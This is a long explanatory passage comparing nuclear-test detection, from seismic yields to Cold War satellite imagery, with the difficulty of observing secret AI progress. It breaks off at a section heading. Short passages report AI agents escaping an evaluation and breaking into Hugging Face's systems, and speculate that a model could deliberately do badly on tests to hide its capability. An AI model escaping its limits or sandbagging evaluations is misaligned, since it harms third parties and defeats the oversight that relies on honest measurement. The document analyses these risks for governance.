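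Radionuclides are the only direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear. A seismometer cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical explosion of the same energy. Leaked radioactive xenon can show that the explosion was nuclear, but the most useful isotope, xenon-133, has a half-life of only 5.2 days, and factories that make medical isotopes also release it.

The CTBTO puts the system's current threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or magnitude 4.2 by the hard-rock formula. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives 100 tons worldwide and less in some regions. The two figures may measure different things, because a network can register an event that is too weak to identify. Kitov finds that the CTBTO's catalog for western China is complete only above about magnitude 4.0, or some 250 tons, which is closer in magnitude to the CTBTO's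 figure. He can find weaker events by searching the records for waveforms that match those of a known event, but only within a few kilometers or tens of kilometers of that event.

The CTBTO (2025) has also claimed that its system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The system's own detection threshold contradicts this for small tests, as does the record of India's tests in May 1998. American seismic stations recorded the explosions on 11 May, even though CIA analysts had missed the preparations. India announced two more tests on 13 May, both below a kiloton, but seismologists never found a signal from either.

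### North Korea's six tests

The CTBTO's system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the only ones any country has declared this century. For each test, the table compares the yield calculated from the CTBTO's magnitude using the hard-rock formula with the range of published estimates.

| Date | mb | Yield by the formula (kilotons) | Published yields (kilotons) | Xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
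| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 | Under 1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2–7 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | 6–16 | Yes, in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 | 7–15 | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | 10–25 | None |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | 100–250 | Traces in South Korea, with a less certain link |

For the first five tests, the published yields are higher than the formula suggests. North Korea buried its bombs deep under a mountain, which weakens the seismic waves, and some agencies measure magnitudes about 0.2 higher than the CTBTO does. The xenon mattered most in 2006, when the explosion was so small that North Korea could have faked it with chemical explosives.

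Seismologists still disagree about whether a much smaller event on 12 May 2010 was an explosion or an earthquake. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* places it within 2 km of the 2009 test and classifies it as a small explosion based on its ratio of P to S waves. Other researchers had found traces of fresh fission products in the region's air that month. But seismologists at Columbia University had also compared P and S waves and concluded that it was an earthquake.

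North Korea's nuclear tests have made its test site harder to monitor. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* reports on a study in *Science* that found 1,399 small earthquakes around the test mountain between 2008 and 2025, with more of them after the 2017 test. Mediafax's *Cutremure tot mai frecvente în zona testelor nucleare din Coreea de Nord* adds that most had magnitudes between 2 and 3, about what a muffled 1-kiloton test would produce. The researchers found no evidence of a test after 2017.

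### The flash of September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes, the first lasting about a millisecond. The shock wave then heats the air around the fireball until it becomes opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave cools, the air clears and the fireball shines again for longer. The United States began launching Vela satellites in 1963 to look for nuclear tests in space and later added light sensors that could detect this double flash.

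On 22 September 1979, an aging Vela satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere in a huge area of southern Africa and the surrounding oceans. The timing of the two flashes suggested a bomb of 2 or 3 kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and all had turned out to be nuclear tests. But no other satellite detected this one, and American planes that searched the air found no bomb debris.

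A White House panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different brightness levels for the second flash, although a distant explosion should produce similar readings in both. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments, which reflected sunlight as they drifted past the sensors.

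Other evidence pointed toward a bomb. The Naval Research Laboratory linked underwater sounds to the area near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico recorded an unusual ripple in the upper atmosphere. Sheep in southeastern Australia had iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of eight days, in their thyroids that autumn. The Ruina panel had found no convincing link to an explosion in the evidence available to it.

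The physicists Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer reopened the case in 2017 and showed that the same satellite's sensors had also given conflicting readings during confirmed tests, though later in the flash, which weakens the panel's main argument. In 2018 they argued that the iodine and the underwater sounds fit a test near the islands. A bomb now looks like the better explanation, but it is unproven because investigators looked for most of the supporting signals after the flash, when a coincidence is easy to find, and nobody collected debris like that of 1949. The main suspect is Israel, possibly with South African help, and neither country has admitted to a test.

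### The allegation against China

On 6 February 2026, the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as saying that China had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and used decoupling to hide them. China denied the allegation. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

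Eleven days later, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Floyd then confirmed that the system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time. He said they were far below the threshold and that the data could not establish their cause.

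Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so he could neither confirm nor rule out a test. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are more than 100 km from the test site. This doesn't rule out a test there, because a 5-degree error in the bearing from such a distant station moves the location by more than 60 km.

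NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes for an explosion without muffling, and the hard-rock formula gives about 5. The next table shows how much larger the bomb could have been if China had muffled it. It applies three sets of muffling factors to the magnitude of 2.75, treating each as a reduction in wave size: Kitov's range for tunnels, the 70-fold reduction of the Mississippi test, and a range of 20 to 40 for cavities in hard rock, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* takes from the US National Academies.

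| Setting | Waves smaller by a factor of | Yield that gives mb 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | 1 | 5 tons |
| Tunnel | 5–10 | 50–120 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 300–700 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 1,600 tons |

The American claim of hundreds of tons could therefore be true only if China dug a large cavity or an unusually effective tunnel. The seismic record alone cannot show that it did. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez say the site is well suited to muffling because it is built into a salt lake. Arms Control Today reports that China's past tests were in granite and other rock, which would make the table's salt row less relevant. Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change around the northern tunnels, though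 China could have used another part of the site.

Small events are common in the region. Kitov didn't know the exact time of the alleged test, so he searched the monitoring system's data for 21 to 23 June across a large area of western China. His software found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. Analysts have not reviewed these detections, but with this many, a weak signal on the right date is poor evidence by itself.

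Nobody has reported radioactive gas or particles from a test that day. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a *Washington Post* report that American intelligence agencies believe China has held a series of very small tests, so secret evidence may exist. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but faults Beijing for not offering a convincing alternative explanation. The public evidence is consistent with a small test but doesn't establish that one took place.

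An inspection might have settled the matter while traces were fresh. The treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

### Known explosions and shared records

Seismologists knew what to look for because a nuclear explosion is a sudden physical event that obeys the same laws in every country, and governments had set off hundreds of them at known places and times. Analysts could use records of those explosions to calibrate their measurements and compare each new signal with known examples. They have far fewer examples of muffled tests, which is one reason for an American experiment on 30 September 2026. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States set off chemical explosives underground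 to improve its detection of low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the blast imitated a muffled bomb in a tunnel. An observer of AI projects would similarly need records from many known training runs to recognize a secret one from its heat or electricity use.

Seismologists also needed one another's records to study earthquakes, which gave them a reason to share data that was unrelated to weapons. The CTBTO now sends its measurements to every member state, so Norwegian scientists could independently check an American accusation against China. This exchange also depends on scientists being able to work across borders. Arab News' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (July 2026) reported that China had held Youlin Chen, an American who had published research on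 detecting North Korea's tests, for nearly two years and planned to try him for spying.

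## Why AI development has no test explosion

A nuclear test gave foreign observers unusually clear evidence. A single explosion sent out waves that seismologists abroad could measure, and it showed that the state had a device that worked. Nobody could mistake it for ordinary commerce. The Soviet Union used more than 100 nuclear explosions for jobs such as hollowing out underground gas stores, and India called its first test, in 1974, peaceful, but a state that can set off a nuclear explosion for peaceful purposes can also make a bomb.

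AI developers produce plenty of events that outsiders notice, and several of these might alert them to a project the way a test explosion alerts them to a nuclear weapons program. Test explosions were not a fully dependable signal, though, because some states built bombs without a declared test.

### Bombs without a test

South Africa built six gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The design is so simple that the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without testing it first. South Africa dismantled its bombs before President F. W. de Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993.

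Most historians think Israel had usable weapons by about 1967. It has never declared a test, and the flash of 1979 is the only serious candidate for an undeclared one. Pakistan first tested in May 1998, but in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush had already declined to certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. An observer who waited for an explosion would have been more than seven years late with Pakistan and would have missed South Africa's bombs.

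A test therefore proved that a state had the bomb, but the absence of a test proved nothing.

### Public release

The most visible event in AI is the release of a new model. Anyone can then use it, so a rival government can run its own tests. If the developer also publishes the weights, as leading Chinese companies often do, foreign experts can study the model on their own machines. If the developer exaggerates what the model can do, customers soon find out.

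But the developer decides whether and when to release a model. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the American developer Anthropic from the inside. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the first had been ready for more than three months.

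In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the recent acceleration shows up only when analysts count the hidden internal models. Someone who tracked only releases could have concluded in good faith that progress was steady.

A public release shows only the minimum a developer can do, because some models are withheld or released in a weaker form. An observer of a rival mostly wants to know the most it can do. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and later offered the public a scaled-back version, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. OpenAI, another American developer, released GPT-6 Astra in September and then abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The next Astra that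 outsiders could use was version 6.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed that November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### A jump on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models. A sudden jump in the best score is not a reliable alarm, because scores are easier to manipulate than seismic waves.

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a model has to work out for itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed. Both results are genuine, but a foreign analyst who saw only one could badly misjudge the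 model.

Developers can also manipulate the score. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can handle. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A developer could raise its result by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company that wanted to hide its progress might skip the tests or have its model deliberately do badly on them.

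### No scale for yield

The time horizon is the nearest thing in AI to a bomb's yield, because it puts models of very different ability on a single scale. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has each model attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

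The calculation works only if the model fails often enough. Suppose the longest tasks in the suite are ten 16-hour tasks, and β is 1.

| Horizon | Expected successes in ten 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5.0 |
| 50 hours | 7.6 |
| 100 hours | 8.6 |
| 200 hours | 9.3 |

At the top of the range, one extra success is enough to double the estimate.

METR's real suite had this problem in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, compared with about 3.4 times for a bomb's yield when the magnitude may be off by 0.2 either way. On 8 May METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.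 According to the same page, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

In November METR extended the scale with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let the scale measure newer models for a while, but only on work that a computer can grade. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title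 that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

People also disagree about what the horizon means outside the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Seismologists argued for years about the right constant for Soviet rock but agreed that they should measure yield, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what to measure even when they can run the model.

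### A result from a hidden model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can confirm those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A correct proof of an open problem is hard to fake, so OpenAI's proof is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. But the company chose what to publish and when, and it had already claimed a result from the same model a month earlier. A state that wanted to hide its project would publish nothing. Even a published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful one took or how much people helped.

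A halt in publication can also be evidence of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The same inference would be weaker in AI because companies already keep many of their methods secret.

### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

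In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that R1 cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. According to a commentary in *The Cipher Brief* that Arnold quotes, their surprise suggests that American intelligence agencies had given no warning.

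Officials' surprise is only indirect evidence of what the agencies knew. DeepSeek had also given public clues by previewing R1 in November 2024 and publishing a technical report on the underlying model in December. Still, the episode shows that a government can watch chips and data centers closely and misjudge what a rival will achieve with them.

The American shock at DeepSeek's R1 resembled the shock of September 1949, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. But the United States discovered the Soviet bomb against Moscow's wishes, while it learned about R1 because DeepSeek put the weights on the internet. If DeepSeek had kept the model private, the US government would have kept its wrong estimate of Chinese AI capabilities.

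### An incident that outsiders notice

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of an OpenAI evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

This incident is the closest parallel to wind-borne radioactive debris from a nuclear test, because the evidence reached outsiders without the developer's consent. Within days, it showed what the agents could do in the real world. But the victim first had to notice what had happened, and then someone had to work out whose agents they were, which would have been harder if the developer had stayed silent.

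The date of an incident is also weak evidence of when the ability behind it first appeared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the public did not learn how serious the July events were until August. A developer that isolates its systems properly may never cause an incident, however capable its AI is. A government could also stage an incident and blame a rival.

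### Sabotage and the need for a red line

A government that plans to attack a rival's AI project needs much earlier and more complete signals than one that only wants a rough idea of the rival's progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The escalation they describe starts with spying, then moves to hidden tampering, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centers.

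*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. For it to work, each side has to recognize when to act. Hendrycks and his coauthors recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The aim would have been to strike before China's first test in October 1964, so even a nuclear test would have come too late to serve as the signal.

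"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes as its main candidate for a red line an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. If the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Arnold doubts that the United States or China could see the other's push for superintelligence coming. Chips, computing capacity and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a push for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites, which strains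 intelligence services, and a breakthrough could come faster than they can confirm it. More aggressive spying also carries a risk, because a state that steals enough to judge its rival's progress can use what it steals to catch up.

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, objects to the red line itself. *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's paper, points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model built to write software also gets better at AI research, even if no one intended it. MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

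Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would improve visibility.

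The cyberattack example answers only part of the objection. A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but a country may not notice that its rival has just automated its research, whereas it would know immediately if its own power grid failed.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how hard it would be to see an AI project cross a critical threshold. The company had set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that said the company had plausibly already passed that point. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also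 found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best estimate that the pace of AI R&D had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The reviewers had internal test scores and interviews with the researchers, but they still found that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that he feared the details would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

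Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025, 13 months before METR published its estimate. A similar delay could use up most of the response time that Hendrycks and Khoja count on. A full recursion would probably be more conspicuous than a doubling, and a foreign intelligence service with access to the company's messages would not have to wait for a report. But the service would have the same ambiguous evidence as METR, and no one inside the company to explain it.

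MIRI's remedy is to apply the ban much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can see those far more easily, much as they could look for enrichment plants without waiting for a nuclear test. But such a ban would also delay useful AI, and it might not work indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without big data centers.

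## Overhead images of nuclear sites, from the U-2 to commercial satellites

Overhead photographs can reveal a nuclear program during construction, years before there is a test for seismometers to record or a plant releasing krypton-85 as it separates plutonium. This works only if someone photographs the right place and recognizes what is there. The United States began photographing Soviet nuclear sites from aircraft in the 1950s and soon moved to satellites. Private companies now sell images sharp enough for civilians to find unannounced missile silos.

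### From spy planes to digital satellites

The U-2 spy plane could fly at 70,000 feet and had a range of 2,950 miles, according to the CIA, and from 1956 to 1960 the Soviet Union could not shoot it down. Each flight photographed a limited strip of land, so planners had to know roughly where to look. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls choosing nuclear targets for the CIA in August 1957, chiefly a secret atomic city near Tomsk in Siberia. The military writer John Gresham reports that the CIA looked for new hydroelectric dams with electricity and water to spare, because nuclear plants need a lot of both. The flights over Soviet territory ended on 1 May 1960, when a missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk.

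That August, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights before it. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in midair. Corona's pictures were much coarser than the U-2's, though. The sharpness of a film camera depends partly on its height and its focal length, which is roughly the distance from the lens to the film:

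smallest detail on the ground = smallest detail on the film × height / focal length

Corona's camera had a focal length of 24 inches. The Gambit satellites, which first flew in July 1963, carried a camera with a focal length of 77 inches, 3.2 times as long. From the same height and with equally sharp film, Gambit should have had a resolution of about 3 feet, compared with about 10 feet for Corona at its best at the time. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) gives a resolution of 2.5 feet for the second Gambit mission, similar to the U-2's.

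A longer lens covers less ground, so the United States used two kinds of satellite. Corona and its successor, Hexagon, searched wide areas, and a single Hexagon frame could cover a strip 370 nautical miles across. Gambit then took more detailed photographs of the places that looked interesting.

| System | In use | Resolution | Coverage and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over the Soviet Union | 1956–1960 | About 0.75 m | A few flights a year |
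| Corona | 1960–1972 | 8–12 m at first, 3–6 m by 1963, 1.8 m at best | Wide areas; film took days to weeks to reach analysts |
| Gambit | 1963–1984 | 0.6–0.75 m at first; best figure still secret in 2012 | Selected sites; most early missions lasted under five days |
| Hexagon | 1971–1984 | 0.6–0.9 m | Wide areas; film as before |
| KH-11 | From 1976 | Secret | Images within minutes |
| Commercial satellites | From 1999 | 1 m pixels at first, 0.25 m now | Varies by company, from daily to on request |

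The resolution of film is the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate. The resolution of a digital image is the width of ground each pixel covers, and it takes about two pixels to separate two objects. By that rule, today's best commercial images are roughly as sharp as Gambit's in the mid-1960s.

The delay in returning film mattered little for a plant that took years to build, but it could make a warning come too late. In August 1968 a Corona satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came back after the invasion. The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance* describes the long debate over a replacement for film-return satellites. The first KH-11, launched on 19 December 1976, used a digital sensor and sent its images to the ground through a relay satellite.

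### How an analyst reads a site

An analyst needs something to compare an unfamiliar building with. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, divides image analysis into four steps: learning about the site from other sources, choosing images, identifying features, and drawing conclusions with a stated degree of certainty. Its example is China's pair of CFR-600 reactors on the coast of Fujian. These fast breeder reactors make more plutonium than they consume, so other governments want to know whether the plutonium will be used in weapons.

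Krawec expects such a reactor to stand in a windowless concrete building 40 to 50 meters long, with a domed roof and a ventilation stack. Its coolant is liquid sodium, which reacts violently with air and water, so the plant also needs argon gas to keep the sodium away from both. In the images she finds a domed building near the center of the site and four thin stacks that could belong to the argon system. A large hall joined to the reactor building by a corridor probably holds the turbines. An image from September 2022, when the second reactor was still under construction, shows the outline of the reactor vessel.

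Knowing the technology also prevents mistakes. Someone used to water-cooled plants might conclude from a lack of steam that the reactor is idle, but a sodium-cooled reactor releases little visible vapor even when running. Krawec instead cites water flowing into the sea in May 2025 as evidence that at least one reactor was operating. This is weaker evidence than the shape of the buildings, because operators also run cooling pumps during tests. Krawec also relied on another researcher's 2023 report that the first reactor had started. None of this evidence shows how much plutonium the reactor has made or what China will do with it.

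Analysts also study how a site is connected to its surroundings. Power lines and transformers indicate how much electricity it can draw, and cooling towers or channels to a river indicate how much heat it must shed. Double fences and guard posts suggest that the owner considers the work sensitive. Analysts can compare images from different dates to find out when builders added each feature and whether they have finished.

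### China before its first test

American analysts used all these clues to study China in the early 1960s, working from images taken by satellites and by U-2s flown by Taiwanese pilots. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an estimate from July 1963, concentrated on two sites.

Analysts recognized a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in northwestern China, because it resembled Soviet ones. This type of plant enriches uranium by pushing a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which takes a huge building and a great deal of electricity. In September 1959 the main building looked largely complete from outside but had no power supply. By June 1963 two power lines linked it to a power station, and workers had installed two of the 38 transformers the analysts expected to see beside it. Corona could hardly have shown such detail at the time, so these images probably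 came from U-2s.

The analysts also measured the building's floor area and concluded that it had enough room for equipment to make reactor fuel, but that making weapon-grade uranium would require at least twice as much space. The fence enclosed room for an extension, and there were some signs that work on one might be starting. The analysts thought the plant could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and probably would not until 1968 or 1969.

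At Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, the analysts saw a heavily guarded installation that they took for an air-cooled plutonium reactor of about 30 megawatts, a type that Britain and France had built. A reactor of that size could produce enough plutonium for one or two crude bombs a year. The analysts believed that it could not have started before early 1962. They allowed a year to irradiate the fuel and another 9 to 12 months to cool it, extract the plutonium and build a device. They therefore estimated that China could test a device in early 1964 at the earliest, though they considered late 1964 or 1965 more likely. They added that China could test at any time if it had another reactor they had not found.

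New images of Lop Nur, in the deserts of Xinjiang, then suggested that a test was close. A picture from April 1964 showed a 325-foot tower. Pictures from 6–9 August showed that builders had marked out more than half of a 19,600-foot-wide circle around the tower and were working on bunkers and instrument sites. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964) concluded that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months.

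The analysts still expected no test that year, because they didn't think China had the material for a bomb. Construction around the Baotou reactor was under way in September 1963 and seemed to have finished by March 1964, so they now thought the reactor had started running in late 1963 at the earliest. A test would take at least 18 months from then, which meant mid-1965 or later. Lanzhou still looked incomplete. The analysts had photographs of only about half of the places where the geography would suit a reactor, but they judged it unlikely that China had a second one running.

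This implied that China would have a test site ready long before it had a bomb to test. The analysts admitted that this was "incongruous", but reasoned that Chinese projects often advanced unevenly and that such a remote site needed an early start. They could also have taken the mismatch as a sign that they were wrong about the material.

Others expected a test sooner. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reports that the Soviet ambassador told an American official in September that China could test at almost any time. On 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that an explosion might come in the near future. CIA analysts meanwhile restudied Baotou and concluded that the reactor had had enough electric power to run since March 1963. On 15 October, the day before China exploded its bomb, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the August judgment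 in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. Preparations at Lop Nur were essentially complete, with a double fence around the tower and lines of instrument platforms extending outward. His memo predicted a test within six to eight months and possibly at any time.

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American detection network, detected the explosion at seven acoustic stations and 11 electromagnetic pulse stations. It estimated the yield at about 19 kilotons. A day later, aircraft from Japan collected debris at about 30,000 feet, and laboratory analysis showed that the bomb had used uranium-235 instead of the expected plutonium.

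Hughes (1964), the State Department's head of intelligence, tried to explain the surprise to Rusk in *The Chinese Test* on 2 November. He wrote that Lanzhou had looked "complete and ready to go" in images from September 1963, but analysts had found reasons to think it was not operating. Most experts had also believed that its single building could not make weapon-grade uranium. None of the other explanations was much better. A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts, which was hard to reconcile with what the Americans knew of China's power grid. An electromagnetic plant could have escaped detection, but it would have been an expensive way to make more than small quantities. The Soviet Union was unlikely to have supplied bomb material, since China was complaining that the Soviets had refused even to provide a sample bomb.

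In the Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964), dated 24 November, analysts settled on Lanzhou as the likeliest source. They suggested that China might have used a batch process, in which operators run partly enriched uranium through the same equipment again. A simplified calculation shows why this could work:

1. Natural uranium has about 0.0072 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238. In 90 percent enriched uranium the ratio is 9, or 1,250 times higher.
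2. Each stage of a diffusion plant multiplies the ratio by the same small factor. A building with half the necessary stages therefore multiplies it by the square root of 1,250, about 35.
3. One pass raises the ratio to 0.25, which is 20 percent enrichment.
4. A second pass multiplies it by 35 again and reaches 90 percent.

The plant makes less this way because it has to do two jobs in turn, but a first test needs only one bomb's worth.

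Burr confirms that the uranium came from Lanzhou. The analysts were probably also wrong about Baotou. Later histories describe the site as a reactor fuel factory and place China's first plutonium production reactor at Jiuquan, where it started up in 1966. Burr, however, mentions a small power reactor at Baotou.

The images showed the Americans the location and size of the main sites and gave them a good record of construction. The August forecast of when Lop Nur would be ready was accurate to within about two weeks. The Americans misjudged what was happening indoors. Lanzhou's floor area limited its output only if China ran the plant in the ordinary way. An observer who judged an AI project by the size of its building would have to make a similar assumption about how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

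These gaps mattered because American officials were considering an attack on the Chinese program. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, warned in April 1964 that even a successful strike might miss some installations and fail to prevent a test.

### The Kalahari, Pokhran and Al Kibar

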